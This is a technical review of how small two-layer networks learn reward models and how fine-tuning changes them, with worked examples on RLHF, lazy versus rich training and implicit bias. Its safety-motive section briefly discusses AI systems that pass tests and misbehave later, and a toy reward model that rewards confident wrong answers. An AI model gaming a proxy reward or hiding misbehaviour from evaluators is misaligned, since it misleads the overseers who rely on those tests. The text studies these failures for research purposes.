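# Small-network theories of how reward models are learned and how fine-tuning changes a model

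## Reward models, fine-tuning and why they are studied in small networks

Reward modelling and fine-tuning are two of the steps developers use to turn a general text predictor into a useful assistant. The networks they train are too complicated for anyone to calculate in advance what training will do to them. Theorists therefore study the same steps in much smaller networks, often with a single hidden layer, where they can solve the equations of training exactly or approximately.

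Developers first pretrain a large language model, a neural network that writes text, by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output, often hundreds of billions of them) on a very large and mixed collection of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training from those weights on a smaller, more specialised set of data, such as medical questions or examples of instructions followed well. Training a fresh network on the specialised data alone usually gives a worse result. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) explain that fine-tuning differs mathematically in its starting point, since most theory assumes that training begins from random weights, while fine-tuning begins from weights that already encode information about related tasks. Starting from pretrained weights might only make a solution quicker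 to reach, or it might also change which solution the scarce new data lead to. Much of the theory is about distinguishing these two effects.

### Learning a reward, then training a policy on it

Fine-tuning on examples works when somebody can supply good answers, but it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and nobody has a formula for helpfulness. Developers can instead train a reward model, a network that gives outputs a numerical score in place of human judgement. People score a sample of responses, or say which of two they prefer, and the network learns to reproduce those judgements. It can then score any number of responses that no person has read.

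In the next stage developers train the language model against the scores. At this point theorists call the language model a policy, written $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over responses. The policy as it stood before this stage is the reference policy, $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

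Here $x$ is a prompt together with a response, and $r(x)$ is its score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi(x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

Take a prompt with two possible answers, scored 1 and 0, and a reference policy that gives each of them half the time. Leaving the policy alone earns an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. Always giving the better answer earns 1, with a divergence of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. At $\beta=1$ that comes to 0.31, which is worse than doing nothing; the best compromise gives the better answer about 73 per cent of the time, for a total of 0.62. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty for always giving the better answer shrinks to 0.07, and the best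 policy gives it almost every time. (The best policy has a general formula, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over temperature.)

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The penalty matters because the scores are estimates. The reward model learned from responses typical of the reference policy, but a policy trained to score highly starts to produce different responses, for which the estimates may be poor. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) use this to distinguish reward modelling from ordinary prediction. The learned scores determine which responses the new policy produces, so a small average error on the old responses guarantees little about the error on the new ones.

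### A network small enough to write down

The simplest network that can still learn features of its own has one hidden layer. It has two layers of weights, hence the name two-layer network:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and each of the $N$ terms is a hidden neuron. The vector $w_j$ is the neuron's feature, the direction in input space it responds to, and the product $w_j\cdot x$ measures how far the input lies along that direction. The bias $b_j$ shifts this value, and the nonlinear activation function $\sigma$ is applied to the result. Without $\sigma$, the network could only add and multiply by constants. A common choice is the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers $a_j$, called the readout, combine the neurons into one output, which for a reward model is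 the score.

With two neurons, features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, no biases and a readout of $(2,-1)$, the input $(3,1)$ gets the score $2\cdot3-1\cdot1=5$. The input $(-3,1)$ switches the first neuron off, so its score is $-1$. The details vary between papers. Boursier and Flammarion use the ReLU and leave out the biases, while Higuchi and colleagues divide the sum by $N$ and use a polynomial for $\sigma$. Removing $\sigma$ gives a linear network, which is even simpler.

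Training begins with a loss $L$, usually the average squared gap between the network's outputs and the correct labels. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves all the weights, written together as $\theta$, a small step that way:

$$\theta_{\rm new}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. If $\eta$ shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the path of $\theta$ becomes a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$, called gradient flow. Theorists like gradient flow because three centuries of work on differential equations have given them far more methods than they have for long sequences of discrete steps.

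Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved an example that is still worth knowing. Reduce the network to one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with no activation function, so that $f(x)=abx$. Let the correct multiplier be $s$. Training then has to bring the product $u=ab$ up to $s$. If the two weights start equal, and the inputs have an average square of 1, gradient flow on half the squared error gives

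$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. Put $s=1$ and $u_0=0.01$. The product is 0.07 at time 1, then 0.36, 0.80 and 0.97 at times 2, 3 and 4. For a while almost nothing happens, then most of the learning comes in a rush. Actual gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes ten steps to reach time 1 and arrives at 0.064 where the flow gives 0.069. So the smooth curve is a fair stand-in here, and a smaller learning rate makes it a better one.

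That calculation needed a known right answer, $s$. Theorists generally get one by using a known function, the teacher, to label the data and training a network, the student, to recover it. In studies of reward learning, the teacher represents true human judgement. Higuchi and colleagues draw random Gaussian inputs, let the true reward depend on a single hidden direction in the input, and add noise to the scores. They can then measure exactly how close the student's features are to that direction. In studies of fine-tuning, the teacher also determines what pretraining did and did not supply. Boursier and Flammarion, for example, give the teacher $m+1$ neurons and start the student with $m of them already in place. Neither is possible with real people, because their true reward function is not available for comparison.

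### What shrinking the network buys

Large models are hard to analyse because they are complex, not because researchers can't see inside them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient of a training run, and that they know the update rule exactly because they chose it. But billions of weights interact nonlinearly, in ways that depend on data nobody can describe in a few equations. A researcher with a large model can therefore measure how training turned out, change something and run it again, but cannot derive the result beforehand. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes a "gold standard" of understanding, which is an exact solution for training and generalisation error over time, for any depth of network and any structure in the data, but existing solutions cover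 far narrower cases.

What a small network offers in exchange is a way to take causes apart. Consider the slow start in the two-weight example. It could come from the tiny initial weights, from a weak signal in the data, or from having two layers. The formula puts the time at which the network is halfway there at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0},$$

which is 2.30 for the numbers above. Start a hundred times smaller and it doubles, to 4.61. Double the signal $s$ instead and it falls to 1.32. Remove a layer, so that a single weight $w$ obeys $dw/dt=s-w$, and the halfway point comes at 0.68 with no plateau at all. The plateau needs the second layer, and the other two settings determine its length. In a large model a developer who saw a sudden jump in ability would have these explanations and a dozen more to choose from.

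Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment of the same kind with a student network of 200 hidden neurons and a teacher network of three. A single multiplier on the student's output determines whether its features turn toward the teacher's directions, which theorists call the rich regime, or barely move while the loss still falls, which they call the lazy regime.

None of these objects looks much like a language model, which is the obvious objection to studying them. Simon and colleagues accept that working up to language models will be slow, and they defend the approach in the near term by pointing to partial successes. The most practical is a rule for scaling a network's settings with its width, which lets developers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This is evidence that some results carry over, but a learning rate is very different from what a reward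 model comes to reward, so it doesn't show that findings about the latter will carry over too. Saxe and colleagues found that nonlinear networks closely followed the curves for linear networks on the task they simulated, but warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

### The safety motive

Some people want this research because they worry about AI systems that pass their tests and misbehave later. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Fine-tuning and RLHF shape the inside of a model only indirectly, through the data and the loss. If the paper's argument is right, no amount of ordinary testing can show developers which of the two networks they have.

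The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has turned the worry into a list of research problems. In its *Learning Theory* agenda, AISI describes most current explanations of failures outside the training distribution as after-the-fact stories, such as "the model latched onto a shortcut". It asks instead for the simplest toy settings in which such a failure is the most probable way for the network to generalise. On reward models and fine-tuning, it asks when optimising a proxy for what people want leads to very bad behaviour, and whether theory can put an upper limit on how fast a model forgets its safety constraints under further fine-tuning. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on questions like these. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme has raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects from more than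 800 applications. One of them, led by Surya Ganguli, who also worked on the two-weight solution, and Eva Silverstein, aims to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

A toy setting of the kind AISI wants can be simple. Suppose a reward model takes two attributes of an answer as input. The first, $x_1$, is $+1$ if the answer is correct and $-1$ if it is wrong. The second, $x_2$, is $+3$ if the tone is confident and $-3$ if it is hesitant. In the training data, every correct answer is confident and every wrong one is hesitant, and people score correct answers $+1$ and wrong ones $-1$. The model's score is $v_1x_1+v_2x_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are learned weights. Any pair of weights with $v_1+3v_2=1$ fits the data perfectly, including $(1,0)$, which rewards correctness alone.

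Gradient flow from zero instead stops at $(0.1,\,0.3)$, because every training input is a multiple of $(1,3)$ and the weights can move only along that line. With these weights, a confident wrong answer scores 0.8 and a hesitant correct one scores $-0.8$. This failure is certain because tone has the larger magnitude in every training input. Theorists call a training procedure's tendency to reach one solution among many that fit equally well its implicit bias.

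If the weights instead start at $(0.8,\,0)$, as if pretraining had already taught the network something about correctness, training on the same data moves them to $(0.82,\,0.06)$, and the confident wrong answer scores $-0.64$. Both models have zero loss, but they rank the two answers in opposite orders.

### Reading a small-network result

AISI also writes that there is "a significant gap between typical training setups and their theoretical models". It lists several things the models leave out, including the noise from training on small batches, momentum (an optimiser's tendency to continue in its recent direction), and the normalisation steps inside modern networks. AISI would accept either a theory of these practices or reasonable assurance that they make no difference. The tone example includes none of these practices, and most published analyses leave out at least some.

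So it is useful to ask which of a theorem's assumptions the result depends on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) does something similar for each theory of deep learning, noting the quantity it controls, the conditions required and the phenomena it leaves out. Proofs usually list many conditions, some of which only keep the algebra short. Removing a condition shows whether it matters. In the tone example, the starting point matters a great deal, since weights that begin at $(1,0)$ never move. The perfect overlap between tone and correctness matters too. If the training data also include some hesitant correct answers, $(1,0)$ becomes the only pair of weights that fits everything, so gradient flow eventually reaches it, though slowly when such answers are rare.

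The other question is what someone would observe in a large network if the result held there. This can be hard to answer because many results concern quantities that exist only in the toy model, such as the angle between a student's feature and the teacher's hidden direction. These results have to be restated in terms of scores or behaviour before anyone can test them in a large network. The tone example is easy to restate. Suppose confidence and correctness go together in a large reward model's training set. If researchers make the confident answers more emphatic, leave the labels unchanged and retrain the model, its scores for confident wrong answers should rise. They should rise less if the starting model could already tell right answers from wrong ones. If the scores don't change, the algebra is still correct, but it doesn't describe the large model.

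## Choosing a network, a data model and a training rule that can be solved

To calculate how a network learns, a theorist must first choose the network, the kind of data, and the rule that updates the weights. Each simplification makes the equations easier to solve but excludes some effects, which can easily include the one the theorist wants to study.

### The network

The easiest choice is a linear model on fixed features. The theorist chooses measurements of an answer, $\phi_1(x),\dots,\phi_k(x)$, and training finds only the coefficients $c_i$ in the score $\sum_i c_i\phi_i(x)$. Every local minimum of the squared loss is then a global minimum, and regression theory applies. Higuchi and colleagues point out that existing theory of learning rewards from a fixed dataset typically takes this form. Such theory explains how the quality of a policy depends on whether the data cover the answers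 the policy produces, but it can't explain where features come from, since the theorist supplied them.

A small case shows how hard this limit is. Suppose people like an answer whose tone matches its correctness, so they reward confidence in a correct answer and hesitation in a wrong one. With $x_1$ for correctness and $x_2$ for tone as before, but both now equal to $+1$ or $-1$, the true reward is $x_1x_2$. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear model on $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores every answer zero, however much data it has, because the product is uncorrelated with either attribute alone. A two-layer ReLU network can represent the reward exactly:

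$$\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2)-1.$$

That takes two hidden neurons and a third for the constant. The linear model would work perfectly if the theorist added $x_1x_2$ to the list of features, but the theorist would then have already done the interesting part of the learning.

Linear networks are one step more complex than linear regression. In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own chain of weights, so with two layers the coefficient of input $i$ is a product of two weights. The network represents the same functions as ordinary regression, but gradient descent takes a different path through them and can end at a different one. It can select among the inputs but can't combine them. A full deep linear network, $W_2W_1x$, can also combine them, because training can align its first layer with whatever directions the task needs. Its output is still linear in $x$, so, like regression,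 it can't fit $x_1x_2$.

Adding an activation function to the hidden layer lets the network respond nonlinearly to the directions it finds. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Feature Learning in Two-layer Networks after One Gradient-step*, examined how much training the hidden layer matters. Their teacher was an S-shaped function (tanh) of the input's projection on one hidden direction, and their student had 2,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons. They first left the hidden layer at its random starting values and fitted only the readout, on 4,000 examples. The student learned only a linear function of the projection, and earlier theorems show that frozen random features can do no better when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The student reproduced the curve when they took a single large gradient step on the hidden layer, using 5,000 further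 examples, before fitting the readout. Their formula for the test error comes from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but it agrees closely with their simulations.

Nobody has a general formula for the whole training path of such a network, so theorists restrict the teacher or analyse one phase of training at a time. They can also let the number of neurons $N$ go to infinity, which turns sums over neurons into averages and removes the randomness of the starting weights. In this limit, training changes the features if the sum over neurons is multiplied by $1/N$, known as mean-field scaling, but not if it is multiplied by $1/\sqrt N$. Under mean-field scaling, theorists track the distribution of all the neurons instead of each one.

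| Network | What it can show | What it cannot show by construction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on fixed features | How much data a reward needs, and how its errors affect a new policy | Learning of features |
| Diagonal linear network | Plateaus; selection of a few inputs; the influence of starting weights on the final solution | New combinations of inputs; nonlinear rewards |
| Deep linear network | The order in which training picks up directions; hidden layers that adapt to the task | Nonlinear rewards |
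| Two-layer nonlinear network | Discovery of a hidden direction and a nonlinear response to it | Features built out of other learned features |
| Infinite width, factor $1/\sqrt N$ | Why training reaches zero error, with the whole path in closed form | Learning of features |
| Infinite width, factor $1/N$ | Learning of features by a large population of neurons | Anything that comes from having few neurons |

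### What the proofs assume about data and training

Gaussian inputs reduce a problem in many dimensions to one in a few. Let $w$ be the direction of a student neuron and $\theta$ the teacher's hidden direction, both of length 1. If the entries of $x$ are independent standard Gaussians, then $w\cdot x$ and $\theta\cdot x$ are jointly Gaussian with correlation $m=w\cdot\theta$, and nothing else about $w$ affects how well that neuron matches the teacher. One equation for $m$ replaces $d$ equations for $w$. With 1,000 inputs a random start gives an $m$ of around 0.03 in size, and learning the feature means bringing it close to 1. (How fast it grows depends on the shape of the true reward along $\theta$, which theorists describe with Hermite polynomials.)

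To be solvable, linear networks need only whitened inputs, meaning that every input direction varies by the same amount and no two are correlated. An error in one direction then produces no gradient in another. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, acknowledge that this is quite a strong assumption, but say that the training path can't be described exactly without it. Whitening also leaves exactly one best-fitting linear function, so these models can't be used to study which of several equally good solutions training prefers. Nor can they show a reward model confusing a confident tone with correctness, because that requires the two to be correlated in the data, which whitening rules out.

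Orthogonal features also simplify the analysis of nonlinear networks. If two features have correlation $\rho$, the gradient for the first coefficient contains its own error plus $\rho$ times the error of the second. At $\rho=0.5$, a first coefficient that is already right moves away from the right value while the second is wrong. When the features are orthogonal, the cross term vanishes and each coefficient has its own equation. Some analyses of ReLU networks also make the training inputs orthogonal. According to *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024), theorists do this to determine in advance which directions the neurons will turn toward.

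A theorist can narrow down the causes of a student network's error by choosing a teacher that the student can represent. Higuchi and colleagues give the student's activation function a polynomial degree at least as high as that of the true reward. Any error beyond the noise in the scores must then come from training or a shortage of data. When the teacher is human judgement, the error could also come from a network that is unable to represent that judgement.

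Training is easier to analyze when every step uses new examples, as in online SGD. The examples are then independent of the current weights, so each step equals the true average gradient plus noise that averages to zero. When an example is reused, the weights already depend on it, and the noise need not average to zero. Higuchi and colleagues draw new samples even for fitting the readout, and Cui and colleagues split their data into two parts to keep this independence. So neither analysis can show what happens when developers train repeatedly on the same small set of human scores.

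Training the layers one after the other also makes the mathematics tractable, which Cui and colleagues say is why theorists do it. While the readout stays fixed, theorists need to follow only the features. Once the features are frozen, fitting the readout is ordinary regression with an explicit solution. This procedure leaves out the feedback between layers, in which a growing readout speeds up feature learning and the features speed up the readout's learning.

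When the starting weights are very small, the network's output is nearly zero at first. The error on each example is then approximately its label, so the neurons barely affect each other's gradients. Kunin and colleagues describe two phases of training. The neurons first turn toward directions set by the data while the output is still close to zero, then grow and fit the labels together. The approximation becomes exact only in the limit as the starting weights approach zero, but weights that start at exactly zero never move.

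Squared loss makes the gradient proportional to the error, so the training equations are linear whenever the network is linear in its weights. By contrast, when the network can separate the data perfectly, no finite weights minimize a classification loss, and the weights keep growing throughout training. Large starting weights make training lazy under these losses too, yet other results describe a final solution that doesn't depend on the size of the starting weights. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) examines this apparent conflict. A theorist who uses a classification loss therefore has to state how far training reduces it. Reward models trained on comparisons between answers usually use a loss of this kind.

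### Lazy and rich training

The size of the starting weights also determines whether the network learns features in any real sense. Close to its starting weights $\theta_0$, any smooth network is approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x;\theta_0).$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the weights. For a given input it is a fixed list of numbers, so the right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the entries of that list. Training is called lazy if the weights stay close enough to $\theta_0$ for the approximation to hold until the network fits the data. The network then behaves like regression on fixed features, which are determined by the random starting weights rather than chosen by hand.

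The inner product of two such lists is the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta),$$

which measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Under gradient flow on half the summed squared error, the output at any input obeys

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big).$$

This equation is exact for every network, but $K$ usually changes along with the weights. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that, with the right scaling, $K$ stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width. The equation is then linear, and the errors on the training set split into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Each pattern shrinks as $e^{-\kappa t}$, where $\kappa$ is its eigenvalue, so patterns with larger eigenvalues shrink faster. This solution does not apply in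 the rich regime, where $K$ changes substantially.

The two-weight network shows both regimes. Write it as $f(x)=vwx$, with $v$ as the readout and $w$ as the feature weight. With a target slope of 1, and the same inputs and loss as before, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=w(1-vw),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=v(1-vw).$$

Multiply the first equation by $v$ and the second by $w$, and the right-hand sides are the same. So $v^2$ and $w^2$ always grow at equal rates, and their difference $\delta=v^2-w^2$ keeps its starting value for the whole of training. It is a conserved quantity. With $u=vw$ for the product,

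$$\frac{du}{dt}=(v^2+w^2)(1-u)=\sqrt{\delta^2+4u^2}\;(1-u).$$

The factor $v^2+w^2$ is the tangent kernel of this network, apart from the inputs. The square root comes from the identity $(v^2+w^2)^2=(v^2-w^2)^2+4v^2w^2$. If $\delta=0$, the speed is proportional to $u$ and the product follows the slow-starting logistic curve that Saxe and colleagues found. If $\delta$ is large, the square root is nearly constant and the error decays exponentially.

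| | Start at $v=w=0.01$ | Start at $v=10,\ w=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved difference $\delta$ | 0 | 100 |
| Final weights | $v=1,\ w=1$ | $v=10.0005,\ w=0.1$ |
| Kernel factor, start to end | 0.0002 to 2 | 100 to 100.02 |
| Product reaches one half at time | 4.6 | 0.007 |
| The same time in the linearised model | about 3,500 | 0.007 |

From the large start, $w$ only has to move by 0.1 to produce the right slope, $v$ hardly moves, and the linearised model is almost perfect. From the small start, the linearised model is wrong by a factor of about 750 because it keeps the kernel fixed, while the actual kernel grows ten-thousandfold. Training one layer at a time fails here for the same reason. With $v$ frozen at 0.01, the product would not reach one half until about time 6,900.

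These times are for gradient flow, and they slightly overstate the advantage of the large start. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 works from the small start, but from $v=10$ the first step takes the product to 10 and the second takes it to about $-73$. From the large start, gradient descent converges only with a learning rate below roughly 0.02.

In this example, which has a single input, the kernel can grow but can't change direction. Kunin and colleagues solved the version in which $w$ is a vector, $f(x)=v\,(w\cdot x)$, where it matters which layer starts larger. Suppose the target coefficients are $(1,0)$. If the readout starts larger, with $v=10$ and $w=0$, then $w$ goes straight to $(0.1,0)$. If the feature starts larger, with $v=0$ and $w=(6,8)$, it points partly in the wrong direction. Within about 0.05 units of time, the readout adjusts to give the best multiple of that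 direction, $(0.36,0.48)$, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.32. The feature then has to turn, but it turns very slowly because the readout is only about 0.06, and the loss doesn't fall to 0.01 until about time 220. Kunin and colleagues call this delayed rich learning, which would be mistaken for lazy learning if the run were observed only up to time 10.

Training can be lazy even when the hidden layer changes, although people often describe lazy training as training in which that layer stays fixed. In the same example, starting from $v=10$ and $w=0$, the hidden layer does all of the learning and $w$ ends up pointing exactly at the target. Training is still lazy because the large readout dominates the kernel, which therefore hardly changes.

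In a ReLU network, a neuron's direction also determines which inputs switch it on. If the readout is large and the feature weights are small, a small change in those weights can switch the neuron on or off for many inputs and so change the kernel. A large readout therefore makes a linear network lazy but can make a ReLU network learn features faster. Kunin and colleagues trained wide ReLU students on the labels of a narrow teacher, with small overall starting weights. The student's neurons aligned closely with the teacher's when the readout started larger, but not at all when the hidden layer started larger. Starting weights that sped up learning in the early layers also made networks generalise sooner on modular arithmetic, a standard test of delayed generalisation.

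Width makes training lazy by spreading the required change over many weights. Take $N=10{,}000$ copies of the two-weight network, with each weight equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and half of the products positive, so that the output starts at zero. If the network divides the sum of products by $\sqrt N=100$, the average product has to rise only to 0.01 for the slope to reach 1, and each weight moves by half a per cent. If it divides by $N$, the average product has to rise to 1, and some weights grow by 55 per cent while others shrink by 36 per cent, whatever the width. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) reaches the lazy result by a similar argument, estimating that the kernel keeps a fixed size as the network widens while its rate of change falls to zero. But this holds only under a particular scaling. In the parameterisation most people use in practice, the starting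 kernel diverges with width, according to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022).

So a theorem about very wide networks may describe a regime that practical networks don't occupy. As a standard example of a theory's limits, Zhao notes that a lazy-regime theorem may explain why training converges at large width but not explain feature learning. The evidence on where ordinary networks fall is mixed. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) found in experiments with deep ReLU networks that standard starting weights lie right at the edge of the lazy regime.

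### Which solution training reaches

When several solutions fit the data, lazy and rich training can end at different ones. Woodworth and colleagues worked this out for a diagonal network in which input $i$ has the coefficient $c_i=p_i^2-n_i^2$, and every $p_i$ and $n_i$ starts at the same value $\alpha$. Using a difference of squares lets the output start at zero without leaving the network stuck there. They proved that if gradient flow fits the data perfectly, it does so with the coefficients that minimise

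$$\sum_i \alpha^2\,h\!\left(\frac{c_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad h(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac z2\right).$$

This penalty is the implicit bias of gradient flow on this network, not a term added to the loss, and $\alpha$ controls its shape. For large $\alpha$, the argument of $h$ is small and $h(z)\approx z^2/4$, so training minimises the sum of squares. For small $\alpha$, the penalty approaches a multiple of the sum of absolute values, $\sum_i|c_i|$.

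Minimising the sum of squares spreads weight across inputs, because two coefficients of ½ have half the sum of squares of a single coefficient of 1. The sum of absolute values is the same in both cases, so spreading the weight doesn't reduce it. If two inputs do the same job but one has larger values, that one needs a smaller coefficient, and putting all the weight on it gives the smallest sum of absolute values. Lazy training therefore uses every input that helps, while rich training keeps a few.

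The reward model in the earlier example was trained only on confident correct answers and hesitant wrong ones, so any coefficients with $c_1+3c_2=1$ fit the data. For the diagonal network, the solution has the form $c_i=2\alpha^2\sinh(\nu x_i)$, where $x=(1,3)$ and $\nu$ is the number that makes the fit exact.

| Starting size $\alpha$ | Coefficient on correctness | Coefficient on tone | Score of a confident wrong answer |
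|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.997 |

At $\alpha=1$ the network already gives the same solution as ordinary regression. As the initialization shrinks, its score stops depending on correctness and depends only on tone. Rich training therefore makes this reward model worse, although some papers present feature learning as the good regime.

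The rich regime works well when the true function depends on only a few inputs. Woodworth and colleagues considered Gaussian inputs with slightly noisy labels, where only $r$ of the $d$ inputs matter. The number of examples needed is proportional to $r\log d$ in the rich limit and to $d$ for the lazy solution. With 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, that is about 35 examples versus 1,000, up to constant factors. In their simulations, the error on new data fell as $\alpha$ shrank, even though every network fitted its training data perfectly.

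The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter outside the rich limit. If the weights for correctness start three times as large as those for tone, perhaps because of earlier training, lazy training ends at $(0.5,\,0.17)$ and a confident wrong answer scores zero. In the rich limit, where the starting weights approach zero, this advantage disappears and the model again learns only tone.

Reaching that limit can require extremely small starting weights. If tone is $\pm1.1$ instead of $\pm3$, it has only a slight edge over correctness, and starting weights of 0.01 leave coefficients of 0.29 on correctness and 0.65 on tone, which is not sparse. Getting the correctness coefficient below 0.01 takes starting weights of about $10^{-11}$. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that, in two-layer diagonal networks, moderately large weights are enough for the lazy solution, but approximating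 the rich one can take exponentially small weights. They suggest that this is why experimenters have found the rich limit hard to demonstrate. The requirement is much milder with three or more layers, so a two-layer analysis may exaggerate how hard sparse solutions are to reach.

Woodworth and colleagues find that width matters too. For products of two matrices with inner width $k$, the outcome depends on the size of the starting output multiplied by $\sqrt k$. A network with $k=10{,}000$ can therefore be lazy even if its starting output is well below 1, provided it is well above 0.01. They proved the exact formula only when the measurement matrices commute, but they saw the same pattern in experiments on filling in missing matrix entries.

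### Exact solutions from lazy to rich

The two-weight formula has a counterpart for whole matrices. Dominé and colleagues solved the linear network $W_2W_1x$, with many inputs and many outputs, for any start that satisfies

$$W_2^{\top}W_2-W_1W_1^{\top}=\lambda I.$$

This is the matrix form of $v^2-w^2=\delta$, and gradient flow conserves it in the same way. The exact solutions also need whitened inputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. Earlier exact solutions for several outputs required $\lambda=0$, which is the rich end. Solutions that allowed other values of $\lambda$ either covered only a single output or had a form too unstable to use.

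They stack $W_1^\top$ on top of $W_2$ in one tall matrix $Q$ and follow the product $QQ^\top$ rather than the weights themselves. One block of this product is $W_2W_1$, the function the network computes, and the diagonal blocks measure how similarly the hidden layer represents different inputs and outputs. Under the assumptions, $QQ^\top$ obeys a matrix Riccati equation, a type of quadratic differential equation with a known explicit solution. This solution gives the loss, the hidden representations and the tangent kernel at every moment of training.

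The solution is easiest to read when the starting weights already line up with the task's own directions. Each direction then has a strength $u(t)$ that rises to its correct value $s$ independently of the others:

$$u(t)=u_0+\gamma(t)\,(s-u_0).$$

As $\lambda\to0$, $\gamma$ becomes the S-shaped curve of the two-weight network, and its timing depends on $s$. As $|\lambda|$ grows large, $\gamma$ approaches $1-e^{-|\lambda|t}$, which doesn't depend on $s$. For example, if two directions with strengths 3 and 1 both start at 0.0001 and $\lambda=0$, the strong one is halfway to its final value at time 1.7 and the weak one at time 4.6. At time 2.5, the strong direction has reached 2.97 while the weak one is still at 0.015. With $\lambda=100$, both are halfway at time 0.007.

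Rich training therefore picks up strong distinctions before weak ones, so stopping early leaves a model with mainly the strong ones. Dominé and colleagues note that this can help generalisation. It presumably helps when the weak distinctions are noise. But if raters responded mostly to style and only slightly to accuracy, a reward model stopped early would learn to reward style and largely miss accuracy.

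In the lazy regime, where $\lambda$ is large, the hidden representation in the layer with large weights carries almost no information about the task. The layer with small weights still picks up the task's structure, although it is too small to affect the kernel. To test whether this structure is useful, Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a tree-structured table of living things and their properties, then taught them one new property of a single item. Networks with $\lambda=0$ extended the property sensibly to related items, as did networks with large positive $\lambda$, where the first layer has the small weights. Networks with large negative $\lambda$ did not. A constant tangent kernel is therefore poor evidence that a network has formed no features that later training could use.

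They also trained the networks on a second task, which could overwrite the first at every value of $\lambda$, so neither regime protects against forgetting. When the second task reversed the first, the exact solution for $\lambda=0$ stopped at a saddle point, which any other value of $\lambda$ avoided. Random noise in the weights after training did the least damage at $\lambda=0$, which is a clear advantage of rich networks.

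Dominé and colleagues show that very wide networks with LeCun initialisation, a common kind of random start, approximately satisfy the balance condition, so it is less artificial than it looks. Assuming whitened inputs is harder to defend for reward models, because the attributes that people respond to in an answer, such as length, tone and accuracy, tend to be correlated.

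## Analysing how a two-layer network learns a reward from scores

Raters often want some detail in an answer but not too much, so the reward rises and then falls as detail increases. A linear network cannot represent such a reward. Higuchi and colleagues analyse how a nonlinear two-layer network learns it from numerical scores, and estimate how many scored examples the network needs before its neurons respond to the attribute the reward depends on.

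### The set-up

With $d$ Gaussian inputs and one hidden direction $\theta$, as in the earlier description of their teacher, each noisy score is

$$y=\sigma_*(\theta\cdot x)+\zeta.$$

Statisticians call this a single-index model, and the one-dimensional function $\sigma_*$ is its link function. Higuchi and colleagues assume $\sigma_*$ is a polynomial with a maximum, so that the reward cannot grow without limit. They draw the noise $\zeta$ uniformly from an interval $[-\tau,\tau]$.

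The student is a two-layer network whose features $w_j$ have length 1. In the first stage of training, its readout stays at small random values of either sign while online SGD moves the features, rescaling each to length 1 after every step. In the second stage the features are frozen and a regression fits the readout. (How errors in that fit affect a policy is a separate matter, and comes later.)

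For example, the link $\sigma_*(u)=6u^2-u^4$, where $u=\theta\cdot x$, describes raters who like answers that are unusual but not extreme. An average answer, with $u=0$, has a reward of 0. The reward rises to 9 at $u=\pm1.73$, returns to 0 at $\pm2.45$ and falls to $-27$ at $\pm3$.

### Why a neuron starts with almost no information

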